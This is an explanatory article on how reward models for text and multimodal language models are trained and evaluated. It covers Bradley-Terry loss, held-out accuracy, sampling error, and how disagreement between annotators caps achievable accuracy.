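# How accurately reward models predict human preferences: multimodal and text-only models compared

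## What a reward model is and what its held-out accuracy measures

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an answer written by a language model. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training adjusts the model so that it scores the preferred answers higher. The usual measure of success is held-out accuracy, the share of comparison pairs outside the training data on which the model scores the preferred answer higher. Guessing gives 50 percent, and a common rule of thumb puts reward models for text at roughly 75 percent. There are also reward models for multimodal language models, which take images and sometimes video as input and answer in text. Published accuracies for these reward models range from below 50 percent to 100 percent. A single model produced both extremes on two different test sets, so an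 accuracy figure means little without a description of the test.

### From a human choice to a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a chatbot by grading its answers and training it toward those with better grades. This takes more grades than people could supply by hand. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical analysis of the method, describes the reward model as the solution to this problem. The reward model is usually much smaller than the language model it helps to train, and it grades new outputs without further annotation. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares it to the environment in classical reinforcement learning. A video game awards points by fixed rules, whereas in RLHF the developer has to learn the rule from people's choices. Developers also use the scores without further training in best-of-N sampling, where they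 draw N answers and keep the one with the highest score.

Suppose a prompt includes a photograph of a bus stop and asks how many people are waiting. One answer gives three, while the other gives four and mentions a dog. An annotator marks which answer they prefer, though a second annotator might well choose the other. Rating scales vary. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert contrasts a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale, used for early versions of Anthropic's Claude, that forces a choice. Almost everyone then reduces the rating to "chosen" and "rejected", so "slightly better" and "much better" become the same label. Other teams collect rankings. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, annotators ranked four to nine answers per prompt, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*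 (2022). A ranking of K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt produced between 6 and 36 pairs.

To build a scalar reward model, one that outputs a single number per answer, the developer takes an existing language model and replaces the layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs a number. The model scores the prompt with the chosen answer, then the prompt with the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the two scores into a probability of preference:

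P(chosen preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected))

The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over the training pairs. If the chosen answer scores 1.3 and the rejected one scores 0.4, the difference is 0.9 and the probability is 1/(1 + e^−0.9), or about 0.71. The loss for this pair is 0.34. If the annotator had picked the other answer, the same scores would give that choice a probability of 0.29 and a loss of 1.24. Training would then push the two scores closer together and eventually reverse their order.

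*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences. The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.3 and 100.4 also give 0.71, and a score of 1.3 has no meaning by itself. Because both answers in a pair share a prompt, the loss does not make scores comparable across prompts.

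### Counting correct pairs

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, define accuracy as the average number of points per labelled pair. A pair gets 1 point if the chosen answer has the higher score, ½ if the two scores are equal, and 0 otherwise. The size of the gap between the scores doesn't affect accuracy. The pair scored 1.3 and 0.4 gets 1 point, and so would a pair scored 9 and −9, although the loss is very different for the two pairs.

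Some studies give no half point for ties. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025), a study of multimodal reward models, requires the chosen answer to score strictly higher, so equal scores earn nothing. This hardly matters for most scalar reward models, because exact ties are rare, but it can decide the result for models that give coarse ratings. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on pairs of generated videos, with labels based on how one video in each pair had been altered, and counted ties as errors. LiFT scored 19.5 percent, which looks far worse than guessing, but it tied on 61 percent of the pairs. Half a point for each tie would bring it to 50 percent, the level of guessing. VisionReward, which tied on 21 percent, would go from 58.0 to about 68.5 percent.

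Some researchers exclude undecided pairs when they calculate accuracy, and the pairs that remain tend to be easier. *SESSE* (2026) presents a judging method that abstains on some pairs and tests it on 1,000 randomly chosen pairs from RewardBench, a curated text benchmark. With ordinary prompting, the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right on 94.5 percent of the pairs the method decided and 69.5 percent of those it abstained on, though it abstained on only about 35. With the weaker Qwen2-VL-7B, the method abstained on 213 pairs and the gap was smaller, with the model right on 69.8 percent of the decided pairs and 66.7 percent of the rest.

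When an annotator marks two answers as equally good, the pair has no chosen answer, so neither the loss nor the definition of accuracy applies to it. Researchers usually discard these ties, which can remove much of the data. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), which assigns labels by rule, starts from 3,600 comparisons and keeps 1,220. Discarding ties also removes the closest calls, so accuracy on the remaining pairs probably overstates how well a model would do on all the pairs an annotator might see.

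Other remedies keep the ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes two extensions of Bradley-Terry, one by Rao and Kupper and one by Davidson, that assign some probability to a tie, and more when the scores are close. *Reward Lightning* (2026), on video generation, uses a loss of this type on the grounds that plain Bradley-Terry often produces sizeable score gaps between tied items. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) counts a tie as zero on a scale from −2 to +2 and uses the average of the annotators' votes as the training target.

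A few benchmarks don't use pairs. In most of *RewardBench 2* (2025), the reward model has to score the one correct answer above three incorrect ones. Guessing gets 25 percent on these questions and 50 percent on pairs, so a score of 60 percent is a better result here than on pairs.

### Adding the image, and the alternative of a written verdict

A multimodal reward model has four parts. A vision encoder divides the image into patches and converts them into vectors, lists of numbers that describe what the patches contain. A projection, usually a small network, converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image vectors, the question and the answer as one sequence. The scalar head, a small added layer, converts the language model's last internal state into a score. Li, Wen and colleagues built one by removing the word-predicting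 layer of InternVL2-8B, an open multimodal model, and attaching a single linear layer. The loss and the accuracy formula are the same as for a text-only model, with the image as an extra input. If the wording of the answers is enough to predict the label, the model can reduce the loss without using the image.

Small changes to the head can affect a reward model's accuracy. In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on about 200,000 multimodal preference pairs and varied only the head. On VL-RewardBench, a shared benchmark of comparisons about images, a single linear layer scored 71.2 percent and a two-layer head with a SiLU activation (a smooth non-linear function) scored 76.5 percent. Heads with three, four and five layers scored lower than the two-layer head.

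A generative judge instead takes both answers at once and writes which is better, sometimes just "1" or "2", sometimes after a passage of reasoning. Developers can prompt a general model to do this or train one for the task. Written reasoning explains the verdict, which a bare score cannot do, but generating it takes far more computation. The verdict may also change when the two answers swap places. A scalar reward model scores each answer separately, so order cannot affect it, as *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) points out. A hybrid, the critic-based reward model, writes a critique of an answer and then scores the critique.

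Which design is more accurate depends on the test. Zhang and colleagues trained a scalar model and a generative judge, R1-Reward, on the same preference data, and gave R1-Reward an extra stage of reinforcement learning. On Multimodal RewardBench, another shared benchmark, R1-Reward scored 76.8 percent and the scalar model 70.0 percent. Averaged across the categories of VL-RewardBench, the scalar model scored 75.6 percent and R1-Reward 71.4 percent. A generative judge with no training for the task scored 58.7 percent on Multimodal RewardBench and 53.1 percent on VL-RewardBench.

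### Four meanings of "held-out"

"Held-out" means only that the test pairs were absent from training. Their similarity to the training pairs varies a good deal, and accuracy varies with it.

The weakest held-out test uses a random split, in which the developer shuffles all the pairs and sets some aside. Suppose an annotator ranks answer A over B and B over C. If the pairs A–B and B–C go into training and A–C into the test, the model has trained on both answers in the test pair, and the correct label follows from the two training labels. The strong correlation between pairs from one ranking also caused a problem in training InstructGPT's reward model. A single pass over the shuffled pairs made the model overfit, so the researchers switched to processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

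A split by prompt keeps every pair from one prompt on the same side, so the model is tested on prompts it has not trained on. Li, He and colleagues split their video data this way because several pairs reuse the same clip. Datasets with different names can also overlap. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* reports that 326 of the 1,247 pairs in VL-RewardBench overlap with RLAIF-V, a training dataset. For models trained on RLAIF-V, it gives separate results on the 921 pairs that don't overlap.

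New annotators are also a harder test, since a reward model can pick up the habits of the people who labelled its training data. The InstructGPT researchers divided their annotators into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, in rotation. Accuracy was 72.4 percent on the preferences of annotators in the training groups and 69.6 percent on those of the group left out. This drop is small, but all the annotators belonged to one team of about 40 screened contractors, so accuracy would probably fall further on the preferences of the general public. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), called evaluation by the same people who supplied the training labels "perilous", because success may reflect the quirks of the labelling process. *LoRe* (2025), which fits reward models to individual users, also defines separate accuracies for users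 in the training data and new users.

All three of these tests are in-distribution, meaning that the test pairs come from the same dataset as the training pairs. An out-of-distribution test uses pairs from a different dataset, which can change the prompts, the annotators, their instructions and the models that wrote the answers all at once, and may also change the kind of label. Li, Wen and colleagues trained and tested reward models on three image datasets. VLFeedback has labels from the AI model GPT-4V, POVID pairs good answers with versions that have errors inserted, and RLHF-V is built from human corrections. The models averaged 91.4 percent on test pairs from the dataset they were trained on and 68.1 percent on pairs from the other two. The model trained on POVID scored 100.0 percent on POVID test pairs and as low as 47.8 percent on the other datasets.

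The size of the drop depends on how well the training comparisons cover the new ones. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) tests this with 10,000 training pairs from each of four text datasets and a common test on one of them, UltraFeedback. Coverage and the size of the score gaps learned from each dataset both helped to explain the differences in accuracy. Training on SHP, which had the best coverage, still gave lower accuracy than training on UltraFeedback's own pairs, which produced larger gaps. Accuracy can also rise on a new dataset if its pairs are easier to tell apart or its labels are cleaner.

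### Sampling error

Even with the type of test fixed, an accuracy figure is an estimate from a limited number of pairs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent pairs as

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

and a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.96 standard errors either way. MM-RLHF-RewardBench, a small multimodal benchmark, has 170 pairs. At an accuracy of 75 percent the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25/170), or 3.3 points, and the interval extends about 6.5 points in each direction. For the 1,247 pairs of VL-RewardBench it extends 2.4 points (2.8 for a model near 50 percent). Scores for a single category are less certain: VL-RewardBench has only 181 pairs in its general category, which brings the margin back above 6 points.

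For small test sets, the formula's 95 percent intervals contain the true value slightly less often than they should. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found that they did so only 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which is more reliable in small samples, or a simple Bayesian one. For 128 correct pairs out of 170, the Wilson interval is nearly the same as the ordinary one, running from 68.3 to 81.2 percent instead of 68.8 to 81.8 percent. The difference grows with fewer pairs or with accuracies near 100 percent.

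Correlated pairs are a bigger problem. If 1,247 pairs came from rankings of four answers, with six pairs per prompt, and the model got each ranking entirely right or entirely wrong, the test would contain only about 208 independent observations. The margin of error would be 5.9 points instead of 2.4. Real correlations are weaker, but on DROP, a reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

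The difference between two models' scores carries the uncertainty of both. In the BaseReward experiment, the best two-layer head scored 5.3 points higher than a linear head. The margin of error is about 3.4 points if the two results are treated as independent, so the gain is probably real. The same two-layer head with a different activation function, Tanh, scored 74.8 against 76.5, a difference well within the noise. *evalci* (2026), which presents a statistics library for evaluations, re-analyses a public comparison of language models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking are not statistically significant. When models share a test set, Miller recommends comparing their results on each pair, because two models often fail on the same pairs and much of the noise then cancels. This requires the result for each pair, which the papers behind the multimodal benchmarks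 used in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* do not release, according to that paper.

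## How disagreement between annotators limits accuracy

When annotators disagree about which answer is better, no model can match all of their labels. The accuracy ceiling is the highest accuracy any model could reach against such labels. A larger test set reduces sampling error but doesn't remove this ceiling. Developers often collect only one label per pair, so they can't observe the ceiling directly, but they can estimate a range for it from a smaller set of pairs that two or more people labelled.

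### From agreement to a ceiling

If a random annotator from the pool prefers answer A to answer B with probability p, two annotators who choose independently both pick A or both pick B with probability p² + (1 − p)². When p is 0.8, they agree with probability 0.68. A reward model's input doesn't identify the annotator who supplied the label, so the model is most accurate when it picks the answer that most annotators prefer. It then matches the label with probability 0.8.

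Both results are simpler in terms of the margin m = |2p − 1|, which is 0 for an evenly split pair and 1 for a unanimous one. On a single pair, two annotators agree with probability (1 + m²)/2, and the best possible accuracy is (1 + m)/2. Averaging over all the pairs, with E for the average, gives the agreement rate a and the ceiling:

a = (1 + E[m²]) / 2

ceiling = (1 + E[m]) / 2

The agreement rate determines E[m²] but not E[m], so it gives only a range for the ceiling. Because m lies between 0 and 1, m² is never larger than m, and the ceiling is at least a. The square of an average is also never larger than the average of the squares, so E[m] is at most √(2a − 1). Together these give

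a ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

If annotators agree 63 percent of the time, the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy is therefore between 63 and 76 percent. At 73 percent agreement the range is 73 to 84 percent, and at 77 percent it is 77 to 87 percent.

Where the ceiling falls within this range depends on how disagreement is distributed across pairs. With 73 percent agreement, the ceiling is lowest if annotators are unanimous on 46 percent of pairs and evenly split on the other 54 percent. A perfect model then correctly predicts all of the unanimous pairs and half of the others, for a total of 73 percent. The ceiling is highest, at about 84 percent, if annotators split about 84 to 16 on every pair. Real data should fall between these extremes. If p, the share of annotators who prefer the first response, took every value from 0 to 1 equally often, annotators would agree on two-thirds of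 pairs and the ceiling would be 75 percent.

A reward model can match an annotator's choices more often than another annotator does. Individual annotators sometimes take the minority view, whereas a model trained on thousands of labels can learn what most annotators prefer. If annotators split 84 to 16 on every pair, two annotators would agree on 73 percent of pairs, while a perfect model, which always picks the majority's choice, would agree with an annotator on 84 percent.

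In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI study of Reddit summaries, two annotators agreed 68.6 percent of the time on pairs of summaries from one of the smaller models. The larger of two reward models agreed with an annotator 70.8 percent of the time, and the majority vote of at least three other annotators did so 74.4 percent of the time. The reward model's lead over a single annotator is within the margin of error. The majority's lead of 5.8 points is about twice its standard error, which suggests that the ceiling is above the bottom of its range. At the bottom, every pair would be either unanimous or evenly split, and a majority vote would predict the next annotator no better than one person does. Since the ceiling can't be lower than the accuracy of any actual predictor, it is probably at least 74 percent for these pairs, and the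 formula puts it at no more than 80.

The ceiling applies only to models that don't use information about who labelled each pair. If annotators have stable but different tastes, a reward model fitted to individual users could exceed the ceiling. If the same annotator would answer differently on another day, no model could predict the difference. The agreement rate doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of disagreement.

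### Measured agreement

The table gives agreement rates from Stiennon and colleagues for summaries, from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* for InstructGPT, and from *Safe RLHF* (2023), which trains separate models for helpfulness and safety. The ceilings are calculated from these rates. The annotators within each row belong to the same group, as the formula requires.

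| Comparisons | People compared with each other | Agreement | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, training data | annotators | 72% | 72–83% |
| Reddit summaries, one supervised model | researchers | 73% | 73–84% |
| Reddit summaries, model tuned on human feedback | annotators | 60.4% | 60–73% |
| News summaries | annotators | 66.9% | 67–79% |
| InstructGPT | annotators who supplied training data | 72.6% | 73–84% |
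| InstructGPT | new annotators | 77.3% | 77–87% |
| *Safe RLHF*, helpfulness only | crowdworkers | 69.0% | 69–81% |
| *Safe RLHF*, safety only | crowdworkers | 66.5% | 67–79% |
| *Safe RLHF*, one overall preference | crowdworkers | 61.7% | 62–74% |

Several of these rates are imprecise. The 73 percent rate for researchers has a standard error of 4 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 65 to 81 percent, and the ceiling from 65 to 89 percent. The 60.4 percent rate for the tuned model has a standard error of 5.9 points.

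Agreement depends heavily on how different the two answers are. In a study by Stiennon and colleagues, researchers agreed with each other about 65 percent of the time when comparing two summaries from a single tuned model, and about 80 percent of the time when comparing a model's summary with one written by a person. The rate rose to about 95 percent when they discussed the comparisons first, so at least part of the disagreement probably came from oversights or different readings of the task. The formula doesn't apply to labels made after discussion, because the researchers no longer chose independently.

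Some published agreement rates compare two different groups, annotators and researchers. On the Reddit summaries, annotators agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other, though the difference is within the margin of error. OpenAI had trained these annotators to share the researchers' judgments, and it dismissed the lowest performers. For its helpful and harmless dataset of chatbot conversations, Anthropic let crowdworkers rely largely on their own ideas of what was helpful or harmful and didn't select them by agreement. Its researchers agreed with them only about 63 percent of the time.

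The range of 63 to 76 percent applies to Anthropic's data only if researchers and crowdworkers count as one pool. If the crowdworkers agreed with each other but judged helpfulness differently from the researchers, a model trained on crowdworker labels could score well above 76 percent on new labels from crowdworkers. The lower limit would still hold, because the researchers' choices predict the crowdworkers' labels 63 percent of the time.

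Screening annotators doesn't always increase agreement. InstructGPT's new annotators came from the same vendors as the original team but took no screening test, and they agreed with each other nearly 5 percentage points more often than the original team did. The screening test measured sensitivity to different groups' preferences and skill at spotting harmful answers, which may have little to do with whether annotators choose the same answer.

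How much annotators agree also depends on the question they are asked. In *Safe RLHF*, crowdworkers agreed least when they had to combine helpfulness and safety into one preference. Asking about helpfulness alone raised agreement by about 7 points, which raises the upper end of the range for the accuracy ceiling from 74 to 81 percent. A model may score higher on the helpfulness labels simply because that question is easier.

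Changing the pool of annotators can even change the majority answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many annotations don't express a preference at all, because people will answer questions they have no opinion on. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators in an analysis of RLHF data, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. An accuracy ceiling estimated from one pool may therefore be wrong for another, even if both pools judge the same answers.

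All of these rates come from text, and they may be too high or too low for comparisons about images. Annotators can check answers against an image, which should increase agreement. In the bus stop example, everyone who counts carefully should find the same number of people. But annotators who only glance at the photograph may choose the better-written answer instead. People score above 90 percent on Multimodal RewardBench 2, which includes images and keeps pairs on which experts largely agree. This puts the ceiling for those pairs above 90 percent, but it is probably lower for image comparisons not selected for agreement.

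### How cleaner test labels raise the score

Developers can raise the accuracy ceiling by changing the test labels or removing pairs, which lets an unchanged model score higher. Suppose 90 percent of annotators prefer answer A on half of the pairs and 60 percent prefer it on the other half. A model that always picks A matches 75 percent of single labels, which is the ceiling. If two people label every pair and the developer keeps only the pairs on which they agree, 67 percent of the pairs remain and the same model scores 87 percent. Requiring three people to agree leaves about half of the pairs and raises the score to 94 percent.

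Majority votes keep the difficult pairs but make their labels more predictable. If 70 percent of annotators prefer A, a single label favours A with probability 0.70, the majority of three labels with probability 0.78, and the majority of five with probability 0.84. Voting doesn't help on an evenly split pair, where the majority is as unpredictable as a single label.

Stiennon and colleagues found that the majority vote of three annotators agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for single annotators. On news summaries, their larger reward model matched 66.5 percent of individual labels and 80.0 percent of majority labels. The size of this gain is uncertain because the 80.0 percent figure has a standard error of 6.1 points and covers only pairs with several labels. However, the score also rose in all three tests on Reddit summaries.

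Developers can get a similar effect with only one label per pair by dropping pairs the annotator found nearly equal as well as ties. Anthropic excluded every comparison in which the crowdworker chose the weakest preference rating available. Stiennon and colleagues chose between reward models using only validation pairs that annotators had labelled with high confidence. They set each annotator's confidence threshold so that labels above it would agree with the researchers' labels about 80 percent of the time.

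### Filtering the training labels

Filtering the training data doesn't change the test set or the maximum accuracy possible on it, so it can raise accuracy only by producing a better model. The evidence that it does so is mixed. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels were less useful than high-confidence ones, but that including them was still better than omitting them. Removing the annotators with the poorest agreement didn't help either.

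Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used summary pairs from the same Reddit dataset, each labelled by several people. On one pair the votes split 11 to 11, while on another all 22 annotators chose the same summary. They built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a spread of agreement levels and one chosen at random. They trained a reward model on each set and tested all four models on the same 1,267 random pairs.

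The model trained on data with a mix of agreement levels was the most accurate, and the model trained on data with the lowest agreement was clearly the worst. The first result is less certain than the second. Gooding and Mansoor plot the accuracies without listing them, and with 1,267 test pairs, each has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. The random training set also had nearly the same distribution of agreement as the mixed one.

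Their explanation is that people agree most when one summary is obviously better, so a model trained only on such pairs may learn superficial signs of quality. They also compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries. On factual consistency, the high-agreement model's scores matched the ratings much better, with a rank correlation of 0.75 against 0.35 for the mixed model. The mixed model did better on relevance (the choice of important content), at 0.74 against 0.51. Filtering by agreement therefore changes which qualities a reward model rewards, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show.

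Reward models can also learn from data with many wrong labels. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) randomly swapped the chosen and rejected answers in four preference datasets and trained reward models from four language models. With 30 percent of the labels swapped, 14 of the 16 combinations kept at least 88 percent of their peak accuracy. The paper overstates this result when it describes performance as unaffected until 30 to 40 percent of labels are wrong. The worst case, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's data, kept only 78.9 percent of its peak accuracy. A model that peaked at 70 percent accuracy would drop to about 55 percent with the same relative loss.

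Random swaps in the training labels do limited damage because they weaken the majority without reversing it. If 80 percent of annotators prefer an answer and 30 percent of the labels are swapped, 62 percent of the labels still favour it. With enough data, a model can learn the same ordering with smaller score gaps. Shen and colleagues observed this pattern when they added noise and the predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5. The same noise in the test labels would reduce measured accuracy much more. A model that matched 80 percent of the clean labels would match only 62 percent of the noisy ones with the same scores.

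Real disagreement between annotators harms accuracy more than randomly swapped labels do. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent annotators in two RLHF datasets were biased in a particular direction. Such errors can reverse the majority preference, and a reward model trained on more of the same labels would only learn the bias more reliably.

### Reward models as a check on human labels

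Having people relabel a large dataset is expensive, so some researchers use reward models to look for bad labels. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, applied eight reward models with high scores on RewardBench to Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. On 7.1 percent of the pairs, none of the eight preferred the answer that the crowdworker had chosen, and on another 18.7 percent only one to three did. They take this low or absent agreement, on over 25 percent of the dataset, as a sign of unreliable labels. The share of such pairs was 39 percent for harmlessness and 21 percent for helpfulness.

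In about 26 percent of cases, fewer than four of the committee's eight models support the human label, so the majority vote contradicts it. This figure is not an error rate, because ordinary disagreement between annotators could explain most of it. If the accuracy ceiling for this dataset is at most 76 percent, even a perfect model would contradict at least 24 percent of the labels. That ceiling is a rough estimate, since it treats researchers and crowdworkers as one pool.

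Yeh and colleagues also had three people relabel 160 of the pairs, with the extra options "both are good" and "both are bad". These annotators supported the original label more often when more of the models did. The researchers then examined the pairs where all eight models rejected the original label and most of the new annotators reversed it, and attributed 64 percent of these to plain mistakes. In one, a user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other activities, and the crowdworker had chosen an answer that suggested board games again. Since all eight models rejected the labels on only 7.1 percent of the dataset, plain mistakes of this kind probably make up less than 5 percent of it, although the sample behind that estimate is small.

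Reward models are an imperfect check. They have to rank one answer above the other, even on the many harmlessness pairs where the human annotators marked both as bad. A unanimous vote among the eight models may also reflect a shared bias. Reward models often learn from the same datasets, including UltraFeedback, where the preferences come from an AI model, and Yeh and colleagues chose all eight for their scores on one benchmark.

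The same problem affects tests of the cleaned data. Yeh and colleagues used their findings to design an automatic cleaning method, then trained a language model on the cleaned data. In 77 percent of comparisons, GPT-4 judged its answers at least as good as those of a model trained on the original data. This is evidence that cleaning improved the answers by GPT-4's standards, but people might judge them differently. Cleaning a test set this way would be harder to justify, because if developers removed every pair on which the committee rejected the human label, reward models similar to the committee's would score higher on the remaining pairs even if all the removed labels were correct.

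## How text-only reward models reach about 75 percent

Text-only reward models usually match between 63 and 76 percent of human labels on held-out pairs, so the 75 percent rule of thumb is near the top of the range. Developers train these models in much the same way. They take a pretrained and instruction-tuned language model, attach a scalar head, and train it with the Bradley-Terry loss on tens of thousands to more than a million human comparisons, normally in a single pass. They then test it on comparisons held back from the same dataset. The choice of test pairs can affect accuracy as much as the training method does. One reward model from Meta scored 63 percent on one set of human labels and 80 percent on another.

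### What each step contributes

In OpenAI's study of Reddit summaries, Stiennon and colleagues tested simpler predictors on the same kind of pairs as their reward models, which gives a rough idea of how much each ingredient contributes to accuracy. The table shows how often each predictor agreed with an annotator about which summary was better (B stands for billion parameters).

| Rule for picking the better summary | Agreement with an annotator |
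|---|---|
| The longer summary | 54.4% |
| The summary that copies more of the post | 58.0% |
| The more probable summary according to a 1.3B language model | 58.7% |
| The more probable summary according to a 6.7B language model | 61.9% |
| The higher score from a 1.3B reward model | 65.8% |
| The higher score from a 6.7B reward model | 70.8% |

The two language models had learned to write summaries but had no training on preferences. Reward models of the same sizes, trained on up to about 64,000 comparisons, did 7 and 9 points better. That gap probably overstates how much the comparisons helped. Each added word makes a text less probable, so the language models picked the longer summary in fewer than 30 percent of pairs, while annotators slightly preferred longer ones. The language models might have scored higher with a fairer method.

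It isn't clear how much the instruction tuning adds. Stiennon and colleagues started from a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries. Meta started from its own chat models. Its report on them, *Llama 2* (2023), explains that a reward model that lacks information the chat model has may reward invented facts because it can't detect them. But Shen and colleagues note that OpenAI got reward models of similar quality from a plain 6B language model and an instruction-tuned one.

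Before training on human comparisons, Anthropic adds a stage called "preference model pre-training", which is meant to reduce the number of human comparisons a model needs. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) studied it in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used it for the reward models behind Anthropic's early assistant, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained first on comparisons made from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and then on crowdworkers' choices.

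The scalar head usually starts with random weights, so the result of training depends partly on chance. Stiennon and colleagues trained between 3 and 10 versions of each reward model, varying the starting weights and the order of the data, and kept the one that was most accurate on a development set.

Most developers use the plain Bradley-Terry loss, but Meta changed it to account for how strongly annotators preferred one answer over the other. Its version subtracts a margin from the score difference before converting the result to a probability, and the margin is larger for pairs that annotators rated further apart. With a margin of 1, the loss for scores of 1.3 and 0.4 rises from 0.34 to 0.74, so training pushes the scores further apart. Meta found that this made its helpfulness model more accurate, especially on clear-cut pairs.

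The gain from training with margins may be small on other datasets. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, used GPT-4 to rate the strength of each preference in part of Anthropic's data. A reward model trained with these ratings as margins scored 61.7 percent on Anthropic's test set, against 60.8 percent without them. Even with 8,000 test pairs, a difference of 0.9 points would be within the margin of error.

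### Why more passes overfit

Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all trained their reward models for a single pass over the comparisons. In Meta's early experiments, longer training could make the reward model overfit, meaning that it kept improving on the training pairs but not on new ones. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic limited every stage of training to one pass for the same reason.

The Bradley-Terry loss helps to explain this. Suppose 70 percent of annotators would prefer answer A to answer B. The score gap that best predicts their choices is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. But the training data usually contains only one label for the pair, and the loss on a single label keeps falling however large the gap becomes.

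During the first pass, the model hasn't trained on the pair, so it can only predict the label from patterns it has learned elsewhere. On later passes, it can also lower the loss by memorising which answer won. For pairs like this one, 30 percent of the labels favour the less popular answer, and the model would memorise those too. It has plenty of capacity to do so, since a 6.7B model trained on 64,000 comparisons has about 100,000 parameters for each label.

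Repeated updates also caused InstructGPT's reward model to overfit within a single pass when the researchers shuffled its pairs. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, each of K ranked answers appears in K − 1 pairs, so with nine answers the model could be updated on the same answer eight times. Keeping each prompt's pairs together prevented this overfitting and saved computation, because the model processed each answer only once.

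### Testing the rule of thumb

The table compares how accurately reward models predict human labels. The figures come from Stiennon and colleagues for OpenAI's summary models, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* for InstructGPT, Bai and colleagues for Anthropic's models, and *Llama 2* for Meta's. Paid annotators supplied all the labels except those in SHP (Stanford Human Preferences), which pairs replies that people wrote on Reddit and takes its labels from readers' votes. Where a paper gives only a range of model sizes, the table shows the largest.

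| Test pairs | Reward model | Training data | Relation to training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries from one language model | OpenAI, 6.7B | about 64,000 pairs | same task | 70.8% |
| News summaries | OpenAI, 6.7B | about 64,000 pairs | different dataset | 66.5% |
| InstructGPT, annotators seen in training | OpenAI, 6B | up to 33,000 prompts, 6–36 pairs each | same annotators | 72.4% |
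| InstructGPT, unseen annotators | OpenAI, 6B | up to 33,000 prompts, 6–36 pairs each | different annotators | 69.6% |
| Anthropic helpfulness, early model's answers | Anthropic, up to 52B | about 160,000 pairs | same dataset | 74% |
| Anthropic helpfulness, best-of-N answers | Anthropic, up to 52B | about 160,000 pairs | same dataset | 70% |
| Anthropic helpfulness, RLHF models' answers | Anthropic, up to 52B | about 160,000 pairs | same dataset | 67% |
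| Meta helpfulness | Meta helpfulness model, up to 70B | drawn from 2.9 million pairs | 1,000 pairs held out per batch | 63.2% |
| Meta safety | Meta safety model, up to 70B | drawn from 2.9 million pairs | 1,000 pairs held out per batch | 64.5% |
| Anthropic helpfulness | Meta helpfulness model, up to 70B | drawn from 2.9 million pairs | dataset in the training mix | 72.0% |
| Anthropic harmlessness | Meta safety model, up to 70B | drawn from 2.9 million pairs | dataset in the training mix | 74.7% |
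| OpenAI summaries | Meta helpfulness model, up to 70B | drawn from 2.9 million pairs | dataset in the training mix | 75.5% |
| SHP | Meta helpfulness model, up to 70B | drawn from 2.9 million pairs | dataset in the training mix | 80.0% |

Only three of the thirteen accuracies are within 2.5 points of 75 percent: Anthropic's early helpfulness pairs, its harmlessness pairs, and OpenAI's summaries as scored by Meta's model. Five are in the 60s, four are between 70 and 72.4 percent, and SHP is well above the rest. Several rows share a model or a dataset, so the median of 70.8 percent is only a rough guide to the field, but it suggests that "low 70s" would be a better rule of thumb for human labels.

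These results were published between 2020 and 2023, and the reward models were built from language models that are now several generations old. Reward models built from newer language models might score higher on the same tests, up to the limit set by disagreement between annotators.

A later comparison of public reward models also produced figures in the low to mid 70s. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) averaged each model's accuracy over four older test sets: Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, SHP, OpenAI's summaries, and a set of 221 pairs about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Eight of the nine highest-ranked models on its leaderboard averaged between 71.4 and 75.3 percent. These averages are closer to the rule of thumb, but they give the 221 pairs as much weight as the 9,000 summary pairs, and some models may have trained on parts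 of these datasets.

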